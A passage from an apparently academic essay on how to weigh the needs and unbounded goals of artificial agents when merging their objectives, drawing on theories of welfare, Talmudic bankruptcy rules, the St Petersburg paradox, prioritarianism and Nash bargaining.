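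The remaining possibility is welfare. If things can go well or badly for an artificial agent, then going without something could harm it, and the harm account would apply to it as it does to people. Otherwise, it has no morally important needs on this account. A stronger preference would make the agent give up more, wait longer or take greater risks to get what it wants, but it wouldn't make the agent capable of being harmed.

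Defenders of preferences can reply that this assumes the wrong theory of welfare. On a simple desire theory, an agent's welfare consists in getting what it desires, so frustrating L's desire for paperclips harms L by definition. They could add that preferences are the best evidence available about an unfamiliar mind. We know roughly what other people need because our bodies and lives are similar to theirs, but outsiders listing an artificial agent's needs might omit whatever matters most to it. Griffin's warning about the scholars applies more strongly to beings that outsiders understand less well.

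A well-known objection to the desire theory comes from Parfit, who imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and then forgetting all about it. Much later the stranger is cured. This fulfils Parfit's desire, but it is hard to believe that it makes his own life go better. Similarly, if L wants paperclips to exist anywhere in the universe, most of its paperclips may fulfil its desire without benefiting L. One could count only the things an agent wants for the agent's own sake, and exclude those it just wants to exist, but philosophers haven't agreed on how to draw that line. Many ways of drawing it imply that an agent benefits less from fulfilling a more impersonal goal.

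Even on the simplest desire theory, L wouldn't need every unit it wants, because failing to gain a benefit is different from suffering a harm. If L has 60 units and others refuse it a sixty-first, it has one paperclip fewer than it might have had, but it has lost nothing and hasn't fallen below any minimum. To call the refusal a harm, someone would have to compare L's position with the complete fulfilment of its goal, and that goal can never be completely fulfilled.

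## Can an insatiable agent claim the greater need?

L could build its case on that comparison. Hungry and sick people are badly off because of what they lack, L might argue, so the natural measure of need is the gap between what someone has and what they want or could have. S has no gap once it holds ten units, but L's goal has no limit, so its gap is infinite whether it holds 90 units or 90 million. By this measure, L would always be infinitely needy, and a rule that favours the neediest would always have to favour it.

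This argument requires unbounded utility, so B can't use it, because B is insatiable but its utility is bounded. An agent with logarithmic utility could use it, even though extra units soon add very little to its utility.

Antifrustrationism directly supports L's claim. This theory of welfare holds that frustrated preferences make a life worse, while satisfying a preference only removes the frustration. The highest possible welfare is therefore zero, which S reaches at ten units. L has endlessly many unmet wants, so its welfare is as far below zero as anyone's could be. But the theory also implies that erasing L's goal would do more for L than any quantity of resources, and L would be unlikely to accept that as help.

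### Levels of well-being and capacities for it

Philosophers have argued about a similar measurement question about animals. If a mouse has much less well-being than almost any person, giving priority to the worse off seems to mean putting mice before people. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, quotes Shelly Kagan as saying that we would then have to shift resources from people in general to mice, snakes, birds and frogs, perhaps by leaving out expensive cheeses for the mice. Kagan finds this absurd. Peter Vallentyne, who discussed the same kind of result in 2005, called it the Problematic Conclusion.

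One way to avoid the conclusion is to measure well-being against what each individual is capable of. McMahan's *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996) develops this idea in discussing people born with very severe cognitive disabilities. Many people think these individuals are badly off because much of what makes a life good is closed to them, and that this gives them a special claim to help. McMahan objects that many animals have comparable capacities, yet hardly anyone thinks a healthy dog is unfortunate. The dog may be flourishing at a level of well-being that would leave an ordinary adult very badly off. McMahan therefore distinguishes an individual's level of well-being from its *fortune*, which is how that level compares with some standard, and concludes that principles such as priority for the worse off seem to concern fortune.

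The right standard is hard to specify. McMahan considers the capacities that are normal for the individual's species, but rejects this standard. He imagines a chimpanzee that is genetically engineered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child, then suffers brain damage that returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. It seems to have suffered a terrible misfortune, although it now lives as chimpanzees normally do. The greatest capacities that the individual could have been born with are no better as a standard. If genetic enhancement is possible, we could all have been born with greater capacities than we have, so we would all count as unfortunate.

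McMahan tentatively judges an individual's fortune by the capacities that the individual has actually had, or was born with the potential to develop. If a stroke had reduced Bertrand Russell to the contentment of a dog, he would have been very unfortunate by this standard. A dog would not be, nor would a person born with capacities like a dog's. McMahan concedes that he can't answer every objection. One objection involves two infants in adjacent cots who will never develop further, one because of a condition present since conception and the other because of later brain damage. It seems arbitrary to call only the second unfortunate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that some critics find comparisons with animals unnecessary and offensive.

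Measuring well-being against capacity solves the problem of the mice, but only because a mouse can't get much better off than a healthy mouse already is. Every creature McMahan discusses has some such limit. If L's well-being can rise for as long as its resources do, every level it reaches is a negligible part of what it could reach. The relative measure therefore directs resources to beings like L however well off they are, whereas the absolute measure directs them to beings that can't have much well-being.

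Crummett's example illustrates the second result. Elves in fantasy stories have roughly the same psychological capacities as humans but live many times longer. Suppose that some elves could live forever, and that a single dose of medicine would give ten more years to either a human of 70 or an elf of 700. The human has already had most of the years a human can live, while the elf has had almost none of its possible years. Measured against capacity, the elf is worse off and should get the dose, and this would still be true if it were 7,000.

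Crummett uses elves to challenge the absolute measure, which implies that humans are far worse off than elves and that society should heavily favour humans. Readers of fantasy don't seem to agree. Crummett's explanation is that people tend to discount natural inequalities. If elves lived longer only because society gave them more resources, readers would object. This explanation applies less well to artificial agents, because people may have designed L's goal, and somebody certainly decides how to divide the stock.

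Tatjana Višak draws a more radical conclusion from the problem of the mice. On Višak's view, any theory of welfare that makes humans much better off than animals must be false, because priority for the worse off would then direct resources to animals that are already almost as well off as they can be. Defining well-being as how close individuals come to their own best possible life would avoid this, but L's well-being would then stay close to zero forever, and even a very wealthy L would be the worst-off member of any group.

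Kagan takes a middle course in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, arguing that animals count morally but count for less than people, because they have fewer of the features that give a being moral importance, or have them to a lesser degree. Crummett explains that Kagan adjusts distributive principles to match, so the minimum acceptable level of well-being might be much lower for a mouse than for a human. Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher moral status than ours, and calls the possibility humbling but not unacceptable. Their minimum would presumably be higher than ours, so a superior being living at a comfortable human level might have a claim against humans at the same level.

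L wouldn't get such a claim merely by wanting more. In Kagan's theory, moral status depends mainly on psychological capacities, and a simple program without them could still want unlimited paperclips. The capacities McMahan considers are also cognitive and emotional, and they matter because they determine what kinds of life an individual could have. L's argument conflates what an agent wants with what it could have, and L's preferences alone don't show that more paperclips would keep making its life better. To use the relative measure, L would have to be more like Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, whose well-being could exceed anything humans can reach.

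### Equal shares of unequal goals

Suppose that L does pass this test, and that S has ten units and L has 90. As on the worst-to-best scale, L counts as the worse off of the two once we measure shares of goals instead of units. L's goal has no limit, but we can give it a finite target of *T* units and see what happens as *T* grows. If S gets *s* units, their shares are equal when

*s*/10 = (100 − *s*)/*T*, which gives *s* = 1000/(10 + *T*).

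If the target *T* is 90, S gets all ten units, because there is enough for both agents. If *T* is 1,000, S gets 0.99 units, and if *T* is a million, it gets about a thousandth of a unit. As *T* grows, S's amount tends to zero, and so does the share of its target that each agent achieves.

When *T* is 1,000, equalising lowers S from 100% of its goal to 9.9% and raises L from 9% to 9.9%. Even someone who accepts that L is worse off might refuse to take 90 percentage points from S to give L less than one. Crummett makes a similar point about mice, drawing on Brouwer and van der Deijl's *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020). Humans can often gain so much more than animals that helping humans makes sense even if animals have priority. The size of the gains favours the being with the greater capacity in that case, but it counts against L when we measure gains as shares of a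 goal.

Whether S keeps its ten units therefore depends on how much priority L gets. If we apply a square-root or logarithmic priority function to shares, S keeps all ten, even when *T* is very large. If we use an Atkinson function with a γ of 2, S gets 9.1 units when *T* is 1,000 and 0.3 when *T* is a million. For any γ above 1, S's amount tends to zero as *T* grows. Those are also the Atkinson functions that are bounded above and so can stop a utility monster from taking everything. A prioritarian who chose one of them for that reason, but measured well-being as a share of each agent's goal, would let L take nearly everything when *T* is large.

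Measuring against capacity also means that an agent can become worse off without losing anything, if its capacity for well-being grows while its actual state stays the same. McMahan accepts this implication of his own account. If an upgrade enabled S to use 1,000 units, its ten units would fall from 100% of its goal to 1%. Agents would therefore have a reason to inflate their targets.

### Treating goals as debts

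Equalising shares, which gives every creditor the same fraction of what they are owed, is a common way to divide a bankrupt estate. Bankruptcy is an example of what economists call a claims problem, in which several parties have claims on a stock too small to meet them all, and a rule specifies how much each should get. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates the formal study of such rules to O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982), although some of the rules are centuries old. Suppose S claims 10 units and L claims 1,000 from an estate of 100.

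| Rule | Principle | S gets | L gets | S gets, as L's claim grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Treat every unit of every claim alike | 0.99 | 99.01 | Ever closer to 0 |
| Constrained equal awards | Give everyone the same amount, up to their claim | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Constrained equal losses | Let everyone fall short by the same amount, with nobody below zero | 0 | 100 | 0 |
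| Contested garment | Split equally only what both parties claim | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Proportional, after cutting claims to the size of the estate | Ignore what nobody could receive, then treat every unit alike | 9.09 | 90.91 | 9.09 |

Aumann and Maschler (1985) explain in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* that in proportional division "one looks at dollars rather than people". S gets little because it holds only ten of the 1,010 units of claim.

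The equal awards rule gives every claimant the same amount, up to the size of their claim. The medieval philosopher and jurist Maimonides adopted it for bankruptcy. S and L split the estate equally until S has the ten it claims, and L gets the rest.

The equal-losses rule comes closest to L's original argument, because it depends only on how far each party falls short. The claims exceed the estate by 910 units, so each party should lose 455. S claims only ten, so it loses all ten and L loses the other 900. L doesn't need anything like an infinite goal to get this result, since S's award starts to fall when L claims more than 90 units and reaches zero when L claims 110.

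The contested-garment rule comes from a case in the Mishna, an ancient code of Jewish law. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person has in effect conceded half the garment, so they split only the half that both claim, which leaves the first with three quarters and the second with one quarter. Similarly, S claims ten units and concedes the other 90, while L concedes nothing. They split the ten that both claim, so S gets five and L gets 95. Filling the claims in a random order gives the same result on average, since S would get ten units if it came first and nothing if L did.

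Another passage of the Mishna describes three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. They share an estate of 100 equally and an estate of 300 in proportion to their claims, but they divide an estate of 200 into 50, 75 and 75. Scholars struggled for some two thousand years to find a single principle behind these figures. Aumann and Maschler then showed that in all three cases, any two of the creditors divide their combined amount as the contested-garment rule requires. With the estate of 200, for example, the first two creditors have 125 between them. The creditor claiming 100 concedes 25 to the other, and they split the remaining 100 equally, so they end up with 50 and 75.

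Aumann and Maschler also suggest a psychological reason for the rule. Creditors who recover less than half of a debt write it off and are glad of whatever they get, while those who recover more than half think about what they have lost. It would be unjust, they add, for one creditor to recover most of a claim while another loses most of theirs. That is reasonable among creditors, but it has a strange effect with L, because S can't have more than half of its claim until L has more than half of its own. If L claims 1,000 units, S gets five units from every estate between 10 and 1,000. If L's claim has no limit, S would get five even from an estate of a million, and its cooling system would be left half repaired because of a shortage that affects only L.

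Thomson's survey lists formal conditions that can help in choosing among the rules. One is that a party should receive its whole claim if there would be enough for everyone after reducing all larger claims to the size of its own. S easily meets this test, since two claims of ten total only 20. For two claimants, equal awards is the only rule that satisfies this condition and never cuts a party's award when its claim grows. A weaker condition guarantees each of two claimants at least half of its claim, or half of the estate if that is smaller. Proportional division and equal losses violate it, while the contested-garment rule gives S exactly this minimum of five.

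L could respond with its own conditions, because Thomson shows that rules and conditions come in mirror-image pairs, one about what people receive and the other about what they go without. Equal awards is paired with equal losses, and the condition that guarantees S its whole claim is paired with one that says a party with a small enough claim should get nothing. The mathematics therefore can't settle the dispute without a reason to focus on receipts or on shortfalls.

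Aumann and Maschler's discussion of real cases suggests such a reason. Maimonides divided bankrupt estates by equal awards, but he used equal losses when several bidders at an auction backed out and had to compensate the seller, with nobody paying more than they had bid. Bankruptcy can also be seen in terms of losses, because the creditors are worse off than before they made their loans. L isn't paying compensation, hasn't lent anything, and never had the 1,000 units it claims, so its shortfall isn't a loss in either sense.

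A larger difference between goals and debts is that a goal may not create a claim at all. In a bankruptcy, as Aumann and Maschler point out, all the claims are valid and there isn't enough money to pay them. If we enter L's goal as a claim for 1,000 units, we assume that wanting something creates a claim to it. Scanlon's example of the monument was meant to cast doubt on that assumption. If only needs create claims, L's entry might be a few units for maintaining its hardware, and there might be enough for everyone.

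### Can resources relieve an unlimited want?

Even if wanting does create a claim, it isn't clear that an infinite shortfall should influence the division, since ten more units would leave L's shortfall infinite. Suppose a rule minimizes the largest shortfall first and breaks ties by minimizing the next largest. No division changes L's shortfall, so the rule gives S the ten units it needs. But if L's target is enormous and finite, the same rule gives S nothing. Under this rule, L has a stronger case with a very large goal than with an infinite one, which is odd if L's case is supposed to rest on its goal being infinite.

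L can fairly object that it prefers 100 units to 90. If nobody else were affected, giving it the extra ten would be an improvement, so a measure that assigns them no value leaves out the size of L's gain. But once we compare gains, the infinite gap no longer supports L's claim, and L has to show that the ten units would benefit it more than they would benefit S. That comparison needs a common scale, and on most of the scales that economists have proposed, the ten units benefit S at least as much as they would benefit L.

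Infinite shortfalls also don't distinguish between insatiable agents. A linear agent with 1,000 units and one with none both fall infinitely short, so we can show that the second is worse off only by using the absolute measure.

A more moderate version of L's argument avoids infinity by capping L's claim at the size of the estate. Aumann and Maschler mention the idea behind this cap, that the part of a debt exceeding the estate may be irrelevant because "you cannot get more than there is". Reducing L's claim from 1,000 to 100 raises S's award from 0.99 to 9.09 under the proportional rule and from zero to five under equal losses. The cap makes no difference under equal awards or the contested-garment rule, which already ignore any part of a claim that exceeds the estate.

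Cutting claims can seem unfair when they are real debts, because someone who lent 1,000 would get no more than someone who lent 100. L has lent nothing, so this objection has little force against cutting its claim. Proportional division with reduced claims also comes closer to serving S in full as the estate grows. S would get 9.99 units from an estate of 10,000.

The protection fails if there are many agents like L. Suppose there are nine, each claiming the whole estate. S's claim is then a tiny part of the total, and proportional division gives S about 1.1 of the ten units it claimed, whether the estate is 100 units or a million. Equal awards would still give S all ten in both cases. Capping claims at the size of the estate limits the influence of one very large claim, but several such claims can still leave S with little of what it claimed, even when the estate is 100,000 times what S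 could use.

L's remaining option is to claim that an unlimited goal is itself a misfortune, like an incurable illness. McMahan's discussion contains reasons to doubt this. He observes that we don't consider ourselves unfortunate for not being gods, although it would be better to be a higher sort of being. He would also be better off if he could fly, move things with his mind or never fall ill, but nobody would call him unfortunate for lacking abilities that everyone else lacks too. Nobody has unlimited resources either, and L is well off with 90 units compared with what others have.

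McMahan also denies that a normal infant is unfortunate, although it is far below the well-being it could reach. The infant hasn't failed to realise its potential, because it hasn't yet had the chance. A person who never gets an education has failed to realise theirs, and McMahan does count that as a misfortune. L might say that refusing it ten units is more like refusing someone an education. But an uneducated person has a definite lack, which teaching can eventually fill, whereas ten more units would leave L in the position it complained of.

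L is perhaps more like the celebrity in another of McMahan's examples. When Michael Jackson was in trouble, people pitied him as though anything short of perfect bliss were a deprivation for a star. McMahan argues that people choose such standards of comparison more or less arbitrarily, and that justice can't depend on them. L's standard is a world made entirely of paperclips. L has a reason to choose it, because it wants such a world, but that gives S no reason to accept that standard.

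None of this makes L's claim weaker than S's when L really has little. If the estate were only 12 units, an equal split would give each agent six, and L's unlimited appetite would not affect its claim. The two agents differ only at the eleventh unit, which L can use and S can't.

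## Unbounded goals when outcomes are uncertain

When there are only 100 units to divide, L can never have more than 100, so its unbounded utility makes little difference. It matters more when gambles are possible. Whoever applies a merged objective may have to decide whether to risk part of the stock on an expedition that will probably find nothing but might find a new galaxy, or a billion of them. Even the best result would benefit S and B only by a limited amount, whereas there is no limit to how much L could gain.

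### The St Petersburg gamble

The oldest puzzle about unlimited prizes is a coin game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … ,

which grows without limit, so a linear agent should pay any finite price to play. Nicolaus Bernoulli discovered the problem, and Daniel Bernoulli published it in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25.

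Gabriel Cramer had proposed a solution in 1728, according to *St. Petersburg paradox*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. If utility is the square root of winnings, the expected utility is finite, and the game is worth about 5.8 units. But the problem returns if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, because their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on. For any unbounded utility function, some sequence of prizes grows fast enough to make the expected utility infinite. S and B don't have this problem. S can use only ten units, so it would value a ticket for the original game at 4.25.

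Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that infinite expected values do real damage. In their example, Lin values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers to swap it for another such ticket, which depends on a different coin, and to add $100. Lin pays $50 to travel to the stranger's house, but on the doorstep learns that the stranger's ticket has come up worth $16. The swap would now bring $116, while Lin's own ticket, still unresolved, is worth more than any finite sum. Lin goes home with the old ticket and $50 less. Lin would have refused the swap whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and so would certainly have done better to stay at home.

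Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another on each of a list of possibilities, it must be at least as good overall, even when the list is infinite. Orthodox decision theory already includes this principle for finite lists. The usual reasons for it are that people who violate it can end up with a strategy that is certain to turn out worse than another, and will sometimes pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs think those reasons are just as good for infinite lists. If they are right, no rational agent has unbounded utilities of the ordinary numerical kind.

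Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that a utility function exists. Suppose L is offered a gamble with a half chance of nothing, a quarter chance of 1 unit, an eighth of 3, a sixteenth of 9, and so on. L prefers a coin toss between nothing and the next outcome up to having any of these outcomes for sure. For example, L would rather toss a coin between nothing and 3 than have 1 for sure. If we replace every outcome in the gamble with such a coin toss, including replacing nothing with a toss between nothing and 1, each part improves, so the whole should be better. But the new probabilities still add up to a half chance of nothing, a quarter chance of 1, an eighth of 3, and so on, so L would have to prefer the gamble to itself.

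The problem is worse when outcomes can be losses as well as gains. Suppose the outcomes are +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second and the third with the fourth, every pair has a negative expected value. If we leave the first by itself and pair the second with the third, and so on, every group has a positive expected value. Whether the gamble seems good or bad therefore depends on how we group the outcomes. L's holdings can't be negative, but a merger might include an agent that minds suffering without limit as well as one that values paperclips without limit.

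Russell and Isaacs allow an alternative to bounded utility in which some things are infinitely better than others, as long as the hierarchy has a top and value is bounded within each level. For example, someone might care about paperclips only to break ties between options that give the same chance of a trip to the aquarium. A merged objective could rank needs above wants in this way, so no prize for L would justify gambling with S's cooling system. But the value of L's paperclips would still need an upper limit within its level, and the slightest extra risk to the cooling system would outweigh any certain gain for L.

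Another response is to deny that such gambles need consideration. Commenters on Christiano's post point out that unbounded utilities cause no trouble if enormous prizes are improbable enough. Christiano doubts that anyone's honest beliefs meet this condition, since our actual uncertainty about how many happy people there could be seems to diverge in the same way. One commenter adds that a standard way of assigning probabilities, which favours hypotheses with short descriptions, always gives too much weight to huge prizes, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

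Russell and Isaacs have doubts about their own conclusion. They discuss a Methuselah who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a dollar if it offered enough extra years. Those preferences seem fine to them, yet they are enough to generate a St Petersburg gamble. "To be honest, we're not sure what to think," they write. That seems a fair response to the arguments, but the parties to a merger would still have to choose some rule for their agreement.

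### Reckless or timid

The problem arises even without infinite sums. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance of getting it is less than one in 10²¹.

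There are three ways to respond, none of them attractive. A *reckless* (or fanatical) theory recommends every trade, so for any sure thing, however good, and any probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble worthwhile. A *timid* theory rejects at least one trade, so it sometimes passes up an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability. The third response is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas set this option aside. For agents that maximise expected utility, being reckless means having unbounded utility and being timid means having bounded utility, so L is reckless, and S and B are timid.

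B is not clearly more sensible than L, because timidity has odd consequences too. If there is a limit to how valuable the world can be, then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people might add almost nothing, just because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago. A limit also doesn't stop B from favoring long shots. Suppose B is almost certain that it already has 200 units, but sees a one-in-a-million chance that its records are wrong and it has none. To B, a unit that arrives only if the records are wrong is worth nearly 500 times as much as one that arrives only if they are right.

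Recklessness is no more appealing when infinite prizes are possible. A reckless agent prefers any chance, however small, of a large enough finite prize to a sure thing. An infinite prize is better still, so the agent also prefers any chance of one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are nearly certain that infinite value is unattainable and must choose between building a utopia and researching ways to attain infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably put almost everything into the research and continue even as it failed.

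One could also ignore very small probabilities. The version that Beckstead and Thomas find most defensible ignores the extreme ends of each gamble except to break ties. A threshold of one in 100,000 rules out L's wildest bets, but it still allows a bet with a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of winning if the prize is big enough, even though winning is still very unlikely. Near the threshold, a tiny change in probability matters more than any change in the prize.

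In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, Schwitzgebel (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people can decline to use formal decision theory where it gives bad results, as they have for most of history. This is good advice for someone considering a hypothetical offer from the devil, but it is less useful to agents designing a successor that will act on whatever they specify. Telling the successor to use judgement when the numbers get large leaves open whose judgement it should copy.

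### One unbounded goal is enough

Beckstead and Thomas apply their dilemma to a person who is unsure which theory of value is true, and the same reasoning applies to a merger. By Harsanyi's theorem, a merged objective that respects unanimity about gambles is a weighted sum with positive weights. If one term has no upper limit and the others can't cancel it, the sum has no upper limit either. A group that includes L is therefore reckless, however many timid members it has. Lowering L's weight doesn't prevent this, because prizes a million times larger offset a weight of one millionth.

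Suppose S's and L's utilities are measured on a common scale, and each unit of resources adds one unit of utility, up to a limit of ten for S. S has ten units of resources and L has none. The group can exchange S's ten units for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹² units for L. The expected gain is 1,000 and the loss is 10, so the gamble raises expected total utility, even though it leaves S with nothing and L will almost certainly get nothing too.

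A priority function helps if the group applies it to each possible outcome before averaging. With the square root, the gamble is worth 0.001 and S's loss counts for 3.16, so S keeps its units. But if the prize is 10²⁰, the gamble is worth 10, so the group takes it.

| Priority function | S's certain loss | A one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹² for L | Prize above which the gamble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
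| None (plain sum) | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| √*w* | 3.16 | 0.001 | 10¹⁹ |
| ln(1 + *w*) | 2.40 | 0.00000003 | A number with about a billion digits |
| 1 − e^(−*w*/10) | 0.63 | 0.000000001 | None |

The logarithm has no upper bound, but the prize needed for a gamble like this one is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agents that expect to stay within the known universe could treat the logarithm as bounded for such a gamble, unless they give some credence to stranger physics that might allow such a prize.

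Only the last function blocks every one-in-a-billion gamble of this kind, but it has the familiar drawback of giving almost no weight to further gains, however large, once L is well off. Like any form of Asymptotic Prioritarianism, it limits only how much each individual can add to the total, so a one-in-a-billion chance of raising more than a billion agents from 0 to 10 would still outweigh S's loss.

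To stop that as well, the parties could cap the merged objective as a whole. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that combining a bounded decision theory with an additive theory of value leads to choices that are better for nobody and worse for some. Suppose the group maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−*T*/10), where *T* is total well-being, and that L will get 90 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The group can give S either ten units on heads or one unit on tails. S prefers a half chance of ten to a half chance of one, and L isn't affected. On heads, L's 90 units already bring the objective so close to its cap that S's ten units add almost nothing. The first option scores 0.50 and the second 0.55, so the group gives S the half chance of one.

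Relaxing unanimity slightly doesn't avoid the dilemma either. Nascimento (*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, 2025) proves that if a merged objective violates unanimity by no more than a fixed amount, it stays within half that amount of some weighted sum. An objective that close to an unbounded sum is also unbounded. So if L has some weight in that sum, a group can protect itself from L's long shots only by violating unanimity by amounts that grow with the prize.

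### When only L is at risk

S had good reason to complain about the billion-to-one gamble, but suppose now that the choice affects only L, which will get either 40 units for sure or a coin toss between 100 and nothing. L is linear, so it prefers the toss, which has an expected value of 50. If the merged objective applies the square root to each outcome, the sure thing scores √40, or 6.32, and the toss scores ½ × √100, or 5, so the successor takes the 40. It would refuse the toss for any prize below 160, even though L would accept any prize above 80.

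This is *ex post* prioritarianism, which applies the priority function *g* to how well off each party ends up and then takes the average over the possible outcomes. The alternative, *ex ante* prioritarianism, averages each party's well-being first and applies *g* to the result:

- ex post: expected value of *g*(*w*₁) + expected value of *g*(*w*₂) + …
- ex ante: *g*(expected *w*₁) + *g*(expected *w*₂) + …

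For L's coin toss, the ex ante score is √50, or 7.07, which is higher than 6.32. When only one party is affected, the ex ante rule always ranks options in the same order as that party's expected well-being.

Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, argues against prioritarians with a case of this kind, adapting Nagel's choice between the city and the suburb so that there is only one child, who has a 50% chance of developing a disability. Ex post prioritarianism favours the city just as strongly as it would if there were two children, one disabled and one not. Otsuka argues that we may do what is best for the child in expectation, since no second child has a competing claim. Parfit had proposed a hybrid that gives priority weight both to outcomes and to prospects. This weakens the case for the city, but according to Otsuka the hybrid still selects it. If both parts count equally,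 the hybrid also ranks L's coin toss below the sure 40, which scores 6.32 + 6.32 = 12.64, while the toss scores 5 + 7.07 = 12.07.

Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, give welfare figures for a similar case. A disabled child would have a welfare of 40 in the city and 20 in the country, while an able-bodied child would have 50 in the city and 90 in the country. If two children move to the country, the disabled one can complain that the move was made to benefit somebody who was already better off. A single child who turned out to be disabled would have no such complaint, because the move gave that same child a higher expected welfare, 55 against 45. Agmon and Hitchens reply for prioritarians that priority needn't be all that matters. Respect for autonomy is a separate reason to choose for someone as they would choose for themselves, and it applies only when nobody else's interests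 are at stake. Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve had tried to exclude this reply by stipulating that the child is too young to have relevant preferences.

Unlike a young child, L has a definite preference about exactly this gamble, so the appeal to autonomy is at its strongest. A prioritarian merger could include a clause that leaves such choices to L. But the clause would rarely apply if the parties have pooled their resources, because any units L won or lost would then affect what is available to everyone.

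### The costs of looking only at prospects

Using the ex ante rule throughout would be simpler, but it would again let L's long shots outweigh S's loss. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹² units raises L's expected well-being from zero to 1,000. Under the square root this counts for 31.6, against S's loss of 3.16. L also wins under the bounded function, where L's prospect counts for close to 1 and S's loss for 0.63. So a bounded priority function reliably stops long shots from winning only if the group applies it to outcomes. If the group applies it to prospects, the slightest chance of a St Petersburg ticket makes L's expected well-being infinite.

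The ex ante rule can also recommend a gamble that is certain to turn out worse, by the rule's own standards, than an available alternative. Suppose a group of two linear agents can either give 16 units to the first, which scores 4 under the square root, or toss a coin and give 9 units to the winner. The toss gives each agent an expectation of 4.5 and scores 4.24, so the rule favours it. But whoever wins, the final outcome will score only 3. Cibinel notes that, under weak assumptions, anyone who accepts two principles must rank policies by a sum of individual utilities. The first principle is unanimity about gambles, and the second is that an option is better if its result is better in every case. Prioritarians must therefore give up at least one. The ex post rule gives up the first, and the ex ante rule gives up the second.

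Ex ante prioritarians may not even respect unanimity when choices are made in sequence. Suppose a coin toss picks a winner from two linear agents, and the successor then either gives both agents 40 units or gives the winner 81 and the loser 9. Before the toss, both agents prefer the unequal division, which gives each an expectation of 45. After the toss, no uncertainty remains, and the sum of square roots is higher for the equal division, at 12.6 against 12. A successor that follows the ex ante rule at every step will therefore choose the equal division, against both agents' original preference. The agents could bind it to the original plan, but it would then have to knowingly favour the better-off agent, which conflicts with the aim of prioritarianism.

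It can be unclear whether a policy has unanimous support. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify that person. Suppose two agents will settle in different galaxies, one rich and one poor, and nobody knows which will go where. A policy would take 10 units from the agent in the rich galaxy and give 12 to the agent in the poor one. If we identify the agents by name, each has an expected gain of 1, so both should agree. But if we identify one of them as "the agent in the rich galaxy", that agent is certain to lose 10. An agreement that gives weight to prospects has to specify which descriptions count.

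Agents deciding whether to merge thus have opposite worries about risk. Under an ex post rule, L hands its decisions to a more cautious successor and loses ten expected units each time the successor faces a choice like the one between 40 and the coin toss. L could still gain overall if the merger prevented a destructive war. Under a plain sum or an ex ante rule, S risks losing everything it needs for a prize that will almost certainly never arrive, and the danger grows with the number of such gambles. Before they consider trading risks, S might insist that the successor never stake S's ten units, and L might insist on the freedom to gamble with the rest. They would also have to decide in advance what happens if L stakes all 90 of its units and loses, since a rule that favours the worse off would then give L the stronger claim to the remaining ten.

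## What satiable and insatiable agents would agree to by bargaining

S and L could also bargain without any principle about need. Each would push for the terms that best serve its own goal and accept only terms that are better for it than no agreement. If S would get its ten units that way, a need-based weight would add nothing for S, and L would have no reason to object to it. So the weight's value to S depends on what S could get by bargaining alone.

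### Multiplying the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagines two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap possessions but have no money. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigns each man a utility for every item and selects the swap that maximizes the product of their gains. Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

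These numbers don't mean that Bill did better. If all of Jack's utilities were a hundred times larger, he would gain 500, but the product for every other swap would also be a hundred times larger, so the same swap would still come first. The Nash solution therefore needs no common scale. It measures each party's gain from the *disagreement point*, which is what that party would have if the talks failed. The parties maximise

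(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d* is a party's utility at the disagreement point.

Nash derives this formula from a few conditions. The agreement must not depend on the units used to measure either party's utility, and no alternative may be better for both parties. If the situation is the same for both, they must gain equally, which Nash describes as equality of bargaining skill. Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen must not change the agreement.

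L's unbounded utility causes no difficulty here as long as there is a limit to what the parties can agree on, such as a stock of 100 units. If the deal could include a St Petersburg ticket for L, the product would have no maximum and the formula would not select any agreement.

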